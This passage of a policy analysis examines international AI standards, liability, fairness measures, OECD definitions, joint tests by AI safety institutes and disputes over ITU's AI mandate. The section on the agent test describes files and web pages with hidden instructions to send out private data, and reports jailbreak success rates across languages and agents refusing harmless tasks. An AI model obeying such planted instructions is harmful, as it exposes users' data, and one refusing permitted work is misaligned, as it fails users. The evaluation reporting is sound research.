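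EN 18286 covers only one of the areas in which providers need standards. The new regulation also requires the Commission to request more standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety laws.

### Buyers, auditors and courts

Customers can give a voluntary standard commercial force without legislation. A bank that buys an AI system to screen loan applications may require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires passing an independent audit. If enough customers demand the certificate, suppliers without one lose business, and the standard becomes mandatory in practice. But the standard sets no minimum performance for AI systems, so the bank still has to test the loan system for accuracy and fairness.

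Public procurement works in the same way on a larger scale. Because the WTO agreement on technical barriers doesn't cover government purchases, a ministry has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, although the procurement agreement may limit it. ICC wants governments to cite common standards in their tenders instead of writing their own specifications. It argues that this would lead smaller companies, which often take no part in standards work and may not know about it, to follow the same approach as everyone else. This is sensible for software that many governments buy, but less suitable for a police force buying facial recognition, because the force probably needs stricter conditions than most customers.

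BSI markets EN 18286 partly on these commercial grounds. On its sales page, *BS EN 18286:2026*, BSI says that using the standard can strengthen the confidence of customers and investors, support access to EU markets and lower a company's exposure to liability. BSI earns money from standards, so it has an interest in making these claims. But the claim about market access is plausible because British companies still have European customers, which also explains why the UK's standards body sells a standard written for EU law even though the UK has left the EU.

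Whether a voluntary standard affects liability depends on the courts. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and either side can cite a standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Following the standard helps the defence but doesn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm after failing to equip the tugs with working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

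An AI company could be in the same position if its industry's standard was three years old and a newer risk was widely known. The paperwork may also hurt a company in court, because a risk assessment that an auditor praised could show that managers knew about a danger and released the system anyway.

### Why governments contest standards more than declarations

Declarations have no comparable route into law. The WTO agreement doesn't oblige a country to base its rules on a G7 communiqué, and signing the Paris Call doesn't give a company a presumption that it complies with the AI Act. In June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, but the statement didn't require any company to change a product.

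The Seoul Statement, a declaration by ISO, IEC and ITU, links technical standards with human rights. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* quotes an IEC vice-president who calls this link a "necessary decisive step". But an auditor can't test a hiring system against the statement until somebody turns it into requirements and a standards body adopts them.

The EU's codes of practice are much closer to law than a declaration is, but even they give no presumption of conformity. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate, although the regulation describes the codes' legal effect as limited. Treaties such as the Council of Europe's AI convention bind their parties, and legislators can copy wording from a declaration, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. In both cases, a government has to decide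 to accept the text, whereas it may have to justify not using a standard.

Governments care about the technical details of voluntary standards because those standards can gain legal and commercial force. Suppose SC 42 adopts a test method that requires access to a model's internal workings. Developers that publish their models can comply at once, while those that keep them private have to give evaluators access. If many countries then base product rules on the method, companies whose practices already match it save money in all of them, and their competitors have to redesign their products or testing.

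ICC complains that some participants use standards projects to pursue "their specific public policy or trade interests". The complaint would be more convincing if it also covered ICC's own members. Companies have trade interests too, and those that argue for "market-driven" standards favor a process in which businesses have a great deal of influence.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Critics object that this system lets unelected committees make moral decisions, such as how often a medical system may be wrong or how unequally a hiring system may treat two groups. They argue that engineers have no special authority to decide what people should have to accept, and that voters can't remove the members of JTC 21.

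Defenders answer that standards supply only the means of achieving the aims that legislators set. According to ICC, standards can help implement a regulation but "cannot extend" it, and they are no substitute for governments. The European Parliament and the Council similarly describe them as "technical solutions". The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements.

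The Act's requirement on bias is a good test of this answer. Providers of high-risk AI must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This is clearly an aim, and elected politicians chose it, but a company also has to know how to measure bias and how much is too much.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose whom to interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in group A and 300 in group B. In both groups, the system selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

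| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 | 70 |
| Total selected, out of 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The system is fair by one common measure, because qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, but biased by another, because it selects 45% of group A and only 31% of group B. If the employer interviewed 450 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, compared with 50 from group A. More engineering can reduce the system's errors, but the system can't satisfy every measure at once as long as it makes some errors and the groups have different shares of qualified applicants. The figures also depend on the employer's definition of "qualified", which may be unfair.

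The Act doesn't specify which measure to use, so somebody else has to choose. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage at which a gap becomes unlawful. If a harmonised standard specifies a measure and a limit, JTC 21 has made the choice. If it instead requires each provider to pick a measure and justify it, the provider chooses, and the presumption of conformity protects the provider. Neither choice is final, because a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination, but most people who miss out on an interview never learn how the system ranked them.

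Legislators did settle another moral question in the same requirement. To check for bias, a company may need data on people's ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects strictly. Parliament and the Council allowed companies to use this data only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate for the purpose, nobody else receives the sensitive data, and the company deletes it after correcting the bias. They also set rules on security, access and record-keeping.

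So the defenders are right about privacy, where legislators weighed the competing interests themselves, but wrong about how much unequal treatment to accept. Their answer also works well for requirements that involve less moral judgment, such as the format of a system's logs.

Wider participation helps a little. The European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). People can now argue more easily that they should be able to read rules that affect them without buying a copy, because in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. The European Commission (2024) has since cited the ruling in its own decisions.

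But consumer experts on a committee are unelected, just like the engineers. It would be better for the Commission to identify the moral questions when it requests a standard, and for legislators to answer the most important ones themselves. The rules on sensitive data show that legislators can write law in that much detail.

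## How risk dialogue and standard-setting are connected

A concern that governments raise in a forum is usually too vague for a standards committee or a legislator to use until someone turns it into a definition, a measurement or a requirement. Governments have done best with definitions, since the OECD's description of an AI system is now part of EU law. Measurement is improving slowly, mostly through joint tests by AI safety institutes. Whether a measurement becomes a requirement depends largely on whether someone proposes a project.

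### A definition that became law

OECD members agreed their first definition of an AI system in May 2019, as part of the Recommendation on AI. They described it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The European Commission wrote its own definition when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It covered software developed with any technique on a list, which included machine learning but also ordinary statistical methods. Such a list can be too broad at first and too narrow a few years later.

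Two weaknesses in the OECD's definition then became clear with the arrival of chatbots. It did not mention outputs such as text and images, and it assumed that people define a system's objectives, although a language model picks up much of its behaviour from training data without anyone specifying it. The OECD Council adopted a new definition on 8 November 2023. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later and used nearly the same words. The Act's preamble says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe copied the OECD's text even more closely in its AI convention.

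ISO and IEC had meanwhile published their own definition in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989.

| | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based | Engineered | Machine-based | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it produces outputs | Not specified | Not specified | Infers from its input | Infers from its input |
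| Is content an output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible, not required |

The ISO/IEC definition is closest to the OECD's old one, and its omission of the word "infers" probably matters most in practice. A program that forecasts next month's sales by averaging the last twelve months fits a literal reading of the ISO/IEC definition, because it produces a forecast for a human-defined objective. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude such simple predictions from the AI Act. A company may therefore need a shorter list of AI systems for the Act than for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

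The OECD also borrowed from others. Both the Commission's 2021 proposal and the ISO/IEC standard mentioned content before the OECD did.

The OECD's revision succeeded partly because it was ready just when EU negotiators needed a definition. Also, 22 of the 27 EU countries belonged to the OECD, so most of the governments negotiating the Act had already accepted the text. But a definition is unusually easy to agree on because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. The revision's success is therefore weak evidence about whether governments could agree on a requirement, such as one on losing control of AI agents.

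### Incidents and company reports

The OECD's expert group published its definitions of incidents and hazards in May 2024. To count as an incident, an event has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers or intellectual property
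- harm to property, communities or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has nearly the same categories as the OECD's, but with a higher threshold for most of them. EU legislators agreed on the Act five months before the OECD published its definitions, so in this case the OECD may well have followed the Act.

In February 2025, the OECD added a common format for incident reports, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. If several countries adopt it, they can count the same things and notice when a fault that harmed people in one country appears in another. But the OECD can't make anyone file a report. Its monitor relies on news stories, so it misses incidents that companies keep out of the press. SC 42's project on incident reporting could help companies keep consistent records, but it would still take a law or a contract to make them report.

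The OECD also runs a reporting system, which it launched on 7 February 2025, for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies answer a questionnaire, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the seven areas it covers: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and work that advances human and global interests. The OECD publishes each company's answers in full under the company's name. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD warns that it doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework.

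Few organisations have taken part in the framework. Nineteen joined the first round (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and 25 had published reports by 4 May 2026 (Center for AI and Digital Policy, *Hiroshima AI Process*). The OECD (2026) released a shorter version that month, with a better interface, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. Its next analysis will include organisations that reported by 1 September 2026.

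The new version will probably raise the number of reports, but a small firm that builds a customer service tool can't tell governments much about the most capable models. The reports could be more useful to standards committees. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate. A committee drafting a standard on risk management can read what companies say they already do, and write requirements that are stricter than common practice but still feasible. It would have to trust the companies' accounts, because the OECD neither certifies nor endorses the reports.

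### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes test models themselves, and ten of them work together. The ten are from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. About a year later it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

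The United States founded the network and helped lead its first joint test, but the reports on the two later tests don't list it among the participants. Its institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that CAISI hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025 and that the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The other members can probably accept these aims as long as the work is about measurement, but the aims would make it awkward to invite China.

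The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, June 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two agents for fraud and leaks, two open models for hacking; none named |
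| Languages | 14, on one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

### Three testers, one model, different scores

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot in which institutes gave the same model the same questions but got different scores. The institutes chose easy benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together.

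| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Instructions for the reading test | Basic, with four worked examples | Basic, without examples | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The gap in maths scores came from the testing software. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs picked out the final answer in different ways. They found these differences by sharing code and reading the transcripts together. After they fixed them, the three scores were less than two points apart.

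The gap in reading comprehension is harder to deal with because nobody had made a mistake. The American team spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. If a standard had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the United Kingdom and Singapore.

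Which score is right depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should try hard to get the model's best performance, because an attacker will. A hospital that plans to use the model with simple instructions learns more from the lower scores. So a standard that names a benchmark and a pass mark, but leaves the instructions and the effort to the tester, doesn't really determine the result.

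### What the language and agent tests added

In the language test, Singapore ran two models in ten languages, while other institutes checked translations and judged the answers. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, most clearly against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules. In Japan's own run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

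The institutes also checked whether an AI model could replace the human judges, which would make testing much cheaper. The AI judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The type of error matters more than these totals. In a Japanese sample of 400 answers from each of two tested models, the AI judge accepted 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable from one model, and 19 of 30 from the other. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

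Human evaluation was also imperfect. Korean reviewers disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Canada's team translated prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts useless as tests of misuse.

The agent test put models in simulated environments with tools such as email and file search. Some tasks directly asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send out private data. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

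The pass rate mixes up dangerous agents with incompetent ones, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry it out. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. A standard for agents would need to score safety and competence separately, especially because a more competent agent may also carry out more harmful requests. The AI judges did worse here than in the language test and disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

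The hacking part of the agent test produced the most readily usable results for a standards committee. Institutes from the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia ran the same tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Repeating each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but going from five attempts to ten barely helped. On one of the two benchmarks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the tasks, so the result of a single attempt would depend partly on luck. An auditor could check a requirement to run at least five attempts and report the spread. The evidence comes from only two models and two benchmarks, though, so a committee would want more before setting that requirement.

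The institutes didn't have equal influence over these tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the published record of all three and finds that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and chose how to score them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya contributed. Canada is a rich country and doesn't appear to have run any models either, so money isn't the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred their roles. But if these tests become the basis for standards, the countries that run them will largely decide what counts as a failure. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test, which seems a modest requirement for results that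 more governments would trust.

### From joint tests to guidance

In July 2026, the network published its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It draws on problems that the pilot had revealed 20 months earlier. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt their prompts to each model to find out what it can do at its best. They should record every change they make and its effect on the results. They should also check an AI judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

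This is good advice, but it covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These tests matter most for the risks governments discuss at summits. The network plans to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

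The guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft, so the United States has shaped much of it despite not taking part in two of the joint tests.

### How the institutes could feed standards

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) expected the institutes to contribute their work to ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU, and to make standard-setting there better and faster. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) looked at how they might do so and compared three possible groups of countries.

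| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration, which are the EU, the United States and nine countries allied or friendly with it | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
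| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary |

A group of like-minded countries could agree quickly and revise its standards often, but China might reject the results and the established standards bodies might resist a new competitor. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff. Talks between the United States and China could build trust between the two leading AI powers, but they would leave out nearly everyone else, including companies and civil society. The institutes would have the smallest role in SC 42, because they could only advise their national standards bodies or send experts to a working group.

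Fort thought the three could run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent. A small group could also write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later. This seems the most promising idea in the analysis because it combines a small group's speed with a large group's legitimacy.

Fort's low mark for SC 42's expertise looks too harsh. Fort bases it on the committee's members being general standards organisations, but they send more than 800 experts, many of whom know AI well. The committee does lack people who have tested the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, many of whom work at the institutes.

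Two years later, the network looks most like the group of like-minded countries. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Declaration but aren't members of the network, while Kenya is a member but didn't sign. The network has written guidance but has not set safety thresholds. The United States and China have announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is close to Fort's example for those two countries, but it came from a leaders' summit rather than the institutes. SC 42 has gained ten participating members since Fort wrote, but it is still slow.

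NIST has made the clearest attempt to move from testing to standards. It writes "zero drafts", texts that standards bodies can use as a starting point. One is about testing AI, and NIST's *Outline* asks reviewers how its approach fits with existing ISO/IEC guidance. A committee that starts with a decent text can save months of drafting. But because the draft comes from one government, some national bodies may suspect that it suits American companies. A zero draft from all ten institutes would be easier to defend.

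### Coordination among the standards bodies

ISO, IEC and ITU cooperate through long-standing joint groups. In July 2025, the president of ISO, the chief executive of IEC and the director of ITU's standardisation arm appeared with the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, at a session in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), Gill told them that the usual process for developing standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI. He added that the number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some standards might overlap.

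The three bodies answered some of this in the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains the full text, with four commitments:

1. Include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how AI affects people, organisations and society in the places where they use it.
2. Better understand how standards and human rights affect each other, and consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system.
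3. Build a more inclusive community to develop and apply standards.
4. Work with companies and governments on training and other capacity-building.

About 270 people from 49 countries attended the summit in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), written as the summit opened, had announced more than 300 people from 65 countries.

The statement contains no deadlines, budget or list of standards to change, and the three bodies made no promise about speed, which was Gill's main complaint. The human rights commitment could still have an effect, because someone who wants a committee to consider discrimination or privacy can now quote the organisation's own promise.

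To reduce the confusion further, they launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at the Geneva session with IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the UK's AI Standards Hub, in response to the Global Digital Compact. It started with more than 700 standards and technical reports, some published and some in preparation. Users can search by keyword and filter by industry or by the activity the AI supports. In a demonstration, the results of a search for "health" included three IEEE standards. A steering committee of the participating bodies runs the database, and the bodies planned to add training in 2026.

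A catalogue of standards helps regulators see what exists before they write a rule. Small countries probably gain the most, because they can't send people to every committee. But a catalogue doesn't show which of two overlapping standards is better, or stop two committees from writing the same thing. For example, listing the distributed ledger committee's proposed framework for trustworthy agents next to SC 42's planned work on agents doesn't settle which committee should do the work. Many ISO and IEC standards also cost money to read, so a user may find the right title and still not know what the standard requires.

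### No duty to respond

Gill also wanted standards work to have closer ties with international scientific panels. The UN Panel has since started work but, as Fort notes, ISO and IEC react to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. A committee has to hold a ballot on a valid proposal and answer comments on its drafts, but no ISO, IEC or ITU procedure seems to require it to respond to the UN Panel's findings.

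The Panel said in July 2026 that nobody had turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. SC 42 was already writing guidance on the subject, but national bodies had finished voting and commenting on the draft in February, so the Panel's finding came too late for their comments. A national body that agrees with the Panel can propose a new project, which would probably take about three years, or wait for the standard's next review, which typically comes after five years.

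Organisations involved in both risk dialogue and standard-setting could bring a finding from one to the other sooner. The OECD, UNESCO and ITU have official links with SC 42, some of which include the right to propose projects. Several governments also run or fund their national standards body and could ask it to act. But each of them has to decide that the finding matters, and nobody notices if none of them acts.

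When the European Commission formally requests a standard, the European standards bodies must tell it within a month whether they accept or refuse. The United States has a similar rule for aviation. Plane crash investigators can't change safety regulations, but the transportation secretary must reply to their recommendations in writing within 90 days.

A rule like this could work for AI. A committee would have, say, six months to publish a short reply to a relevant finding, stating whether it has a project on the subject, plans one or sees no need for one. The Panel isn't allowed to make recommendations, so someone else, perhaps the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, would have to pick the findings that need a reply. ITU's member states could adopt the rule for ITU, but the UN has no authority over ISO and IEC, so their own members would have to agree to it. Some committees would probably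 send uninformative replies, but national bodies and journalists could then ask them why.

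## How the limits of a body's mandate are set and disputed

Nobody assigned general AI standards to ISO and IEC, ethics to UNESCO, or the definition of an AI system to the OECD. Political scientists have two explanations for such roles. Overlapping bodies may gradually settle into separate tasks, or governments may take each issue to whichever body suits them. ITU is a good test of both explanations because it writes technical standards and convenes dialogue, and its members disagreed in 2026 about what it should do on AI.

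### How roles emerge without a planner

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude explain in *A Theory of Emerging Order within Institutional Complexes* (2014) how competition between institutions can end in a division of labour. If two bodies start to make rules on the same subject, countries that belong to both would have to live with any contradictions. A government that prefers one body can't easily ignore the other, because it has interests and obligations there too. Members therefore use their influence in each body to prevent clashes, and each body comes to concentrate on what it does best. Nobody has to plan this division, but the bodies must share many members.

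For AI, this suggests that ITU will concentrate on telecommunications and leave general AI standards to SC 42. But the pressure to specialise is probably weaker than the membership lists suggest, because a country often sends its telecommunications ministry to ITU and its national standards body to ISO, and neither may notice that the other has supported a similar project. If the resulting standards conflict, companies bear most of the cost.

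The other explanation is forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the body whose members, voting rules or legal powers favour its position. *Regime Shifting* (2004), by the law professor Laurence Helfer, describes a well-known case. In the 1980s, developing countries resisted stronger intellectual property rules in a specialised UN agency, so the United States and the European Community moved the issue into trade negotiations, where they could back the rules with trade sanctions. After they succeeded, developing countries took their objections to bodies that deal with health, biodiversity and human rights.

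If governments treat AI in the same way, the United States will favour small groups of allies and standards bodies where companies have a lot of influence. China and many developing countries will favour UN bodies, where every state has a vote. The same subjects will keep coming up in different bodies, and the bodies' roles won't settle. A government may also stay in a body it distrusts to keep that body's mandate small.

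This last tactic is hard to tell apart from specialisation. A government that asks ITU to keep to telecommunications may want to avoid duplication or to protect a forum it prefers. A more informative test is whether governments with different interests accept the same limit, and whether the body then stays within it.

### What ITU's members have authorised

ITU's Constitution gives it responsibility for telecommunications, which it defines as the transmission, emission or reception of signals, sounds, images or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means. "Intelligence" here has its old meaning of information. The definition therefore covers sending a question to a chatbot but not the computation that produces the answer. Governments can amend the Constitution only with the support of two-thirds of the delegations at a Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years.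 In practice, they usually adjust ITU's tasks by resolution.

Governments adopted ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, at the conference in Bucharest in 2022. They gave ITU two main tasks "within its mandate and core competencies". It should study and share ways of using AI to make telecommunications more efficient, and help build the networks that AI needs. They also told the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies, for example through AI for Good, and to report every year.

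The ITU resolution does not mention governance, regulation, ethics or safety. It mentions standards only in a passage on other organisations' work, which names UNESCO, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the ISO/IEC joint committee. ITU did not need the resolution in order to write standards, but its members were clearly aware that many other bodies were already working in the field.

This is close to what Gehring and Faude would expect. The resolution combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID post by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski. He describes the result as a global consensus. So even the United States and China accepted a narrow role for ITU in 2022.

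Since then, the conferences that govern two of ITU's three sectors have adopted AI resolutions of their own.

| Conference | Resolution | Main task on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference, Bucharest, 2022 | 214 | Use AI to improve telecommunications, and telecommunications to support AI |
| Standardization assembly, New Delhi, 2024 | 101 | Give priority to "responsible, safe, and inclusive AI" in standards work |
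| Development conference, Baku, 2025 | 91 | Give technical help and training, mainly to developing countries |

The wording on "safe" AI comes from *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024), ITU's announcement at the end of the New Delhi assembly. Asia-Pacific governments have also drafted a proposal for standards work on AI safety and trustworthiness. China leads the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Its title, as given on the page *New Res (AI)* from APT, the region's telecommunications organisation, still limits the work to "telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies).

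Egypt proposed the resolution in Baku. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that negotiations took more than ten days and 12 formal sessions, in which Egypt had to answer concerns from regional groups and individual countries. Egypt also had AI added as a core theme for the study group on digital transformation, which it is due to chair.

Each of the three conferences can add tasks without repeating the limits that an earlier one set. A member that wants to keep ITU's role small therefore has to argue its case at all three, since those that want a larger role may need to succeed at only one.

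### Work beyond telecommunications

ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council in March, relies on all three resolutions. An internal review had found over 100 AI activities, and ITU had more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. The Secretary-General grouped the work under three headings, the last of which is "Standards and policy", and asked for more money.

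Much of ITU's AI work fits the 2022 resolution easily, such as tools for running 5G networks and monitoring the radio spectrum. Other work is less closely connected to it, including a course where government officials draft five-year plans for AI governance, an AI advice service that ITU is helping to build for small farmers in Lesotho, and a standard on AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots. ITU's role in the secretariat of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue has a separate basis, because the UN General Assembly created both.

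One example is a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. ITU adopted it in March 2025 as F.748.44, part of a series on "non-telephone telecommunication services". The models' link to telecommunications is that people use them over networks, which is also true of most software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a Chinese state-backed research academy is leading an effort to turn the standard into a worldwide testing system.

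Forum shopping explains China's activity at ITU better than specialisation does. The network of AI safety institutes also does technical work, including joint tests, but China isn't in it. At ITU, China is a full member and its companies can join. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese experts are also active in SC 42. A security strategist who chairs ITU's study group on cybersecurity complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, whereas "my friends in China" have planned and organised. China's influence at ITU may therefore be due as much to Western companies' lack of interest as to a Chinese strategy.

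In July 2026, ITU launched a group on how to verify an AI agent's identity. Huawei and China Mobile supported it, but so did the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea, so standards for AI agents don't divide neatly between China and the West. Agents communicate over networks, which gives ITU a good claim to this subject, but SC 42 and ISO's committee on distributed ledgers also have plans for agents. If Gehring and Faude are right, the members these committees share should eventually push them into separate roles, but this hasn't happened yet.

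Both theories focus more on governments than on an organisation's own staff. The Secretary-General started the internal review and proposed a single ITU "offering" on AI. Staff who run popular programmes have good reasons to expand them, and loosely worded resolutions give them plenty of room to do so.

### The AI for Good summit and Commission

AI for Good is the most visible of these programmes. ITU has run it since 2017 and now has more than 50 UN partners. Its main event is an annual summit, but it also runs almost daily webinars, competitions for start-ups and a matchmaking service with over 55,000 members throughout the year. The 2026 summit and a related UN forum on digital development drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

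This part of ITU's dialogue work has a firm basis because governments named AI for Good in Resolution 214. They referred to it as a way to work with other UN agencies on using AI for sustainable development, but critics think it has moved away from that purpose. An officer of the digital rights group Access Now told Stokel-Walker that participants had "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". The group planned a "Not AI for Good" summit in response.

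The same criticism applies even more to the AI for Good Global Commission, which President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched in July 2026. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is represented.

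The Commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow the divides between countries, but it can't make rules. Its founders modelled it on a commission for broadband that ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's population is still offline, though a commission without money or legal powers could hardly have connected them.

An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that civil society and academics had no seats. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that local organisations are often the first to hear from people AI has harmed. The objection is strong because several members work for companies that sell the chips and computing services that wider access requires, so they know a lot about supplying AI but aren't well placed to tell a government when to buy less of it.

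### The American proposal before Doha

The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026. Before it opened, members had filed six proposals to change Resolution 214. Rutkowski considers five of them modest: those from the African Telecommunication Union, the European group CEPT, the Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Vietnam together. The sixth came from the United States, which had helped to write the original text. It would have:

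- replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"
- removed references to shared concerns
- prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The new name came from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Resolution 214 is mostly about running networks well, so the new name would have applied even to a program that predicts congestion on a mobile network.

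The change would also have made the terminology in ITU's main AI resolution inconsistent with its other two AI resolutions, with the resolution on the UN Panel and with the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Readers could reasonably have thought that ITU was dealing with a different technology. Translators would have had to find a matching term in five other official languages.

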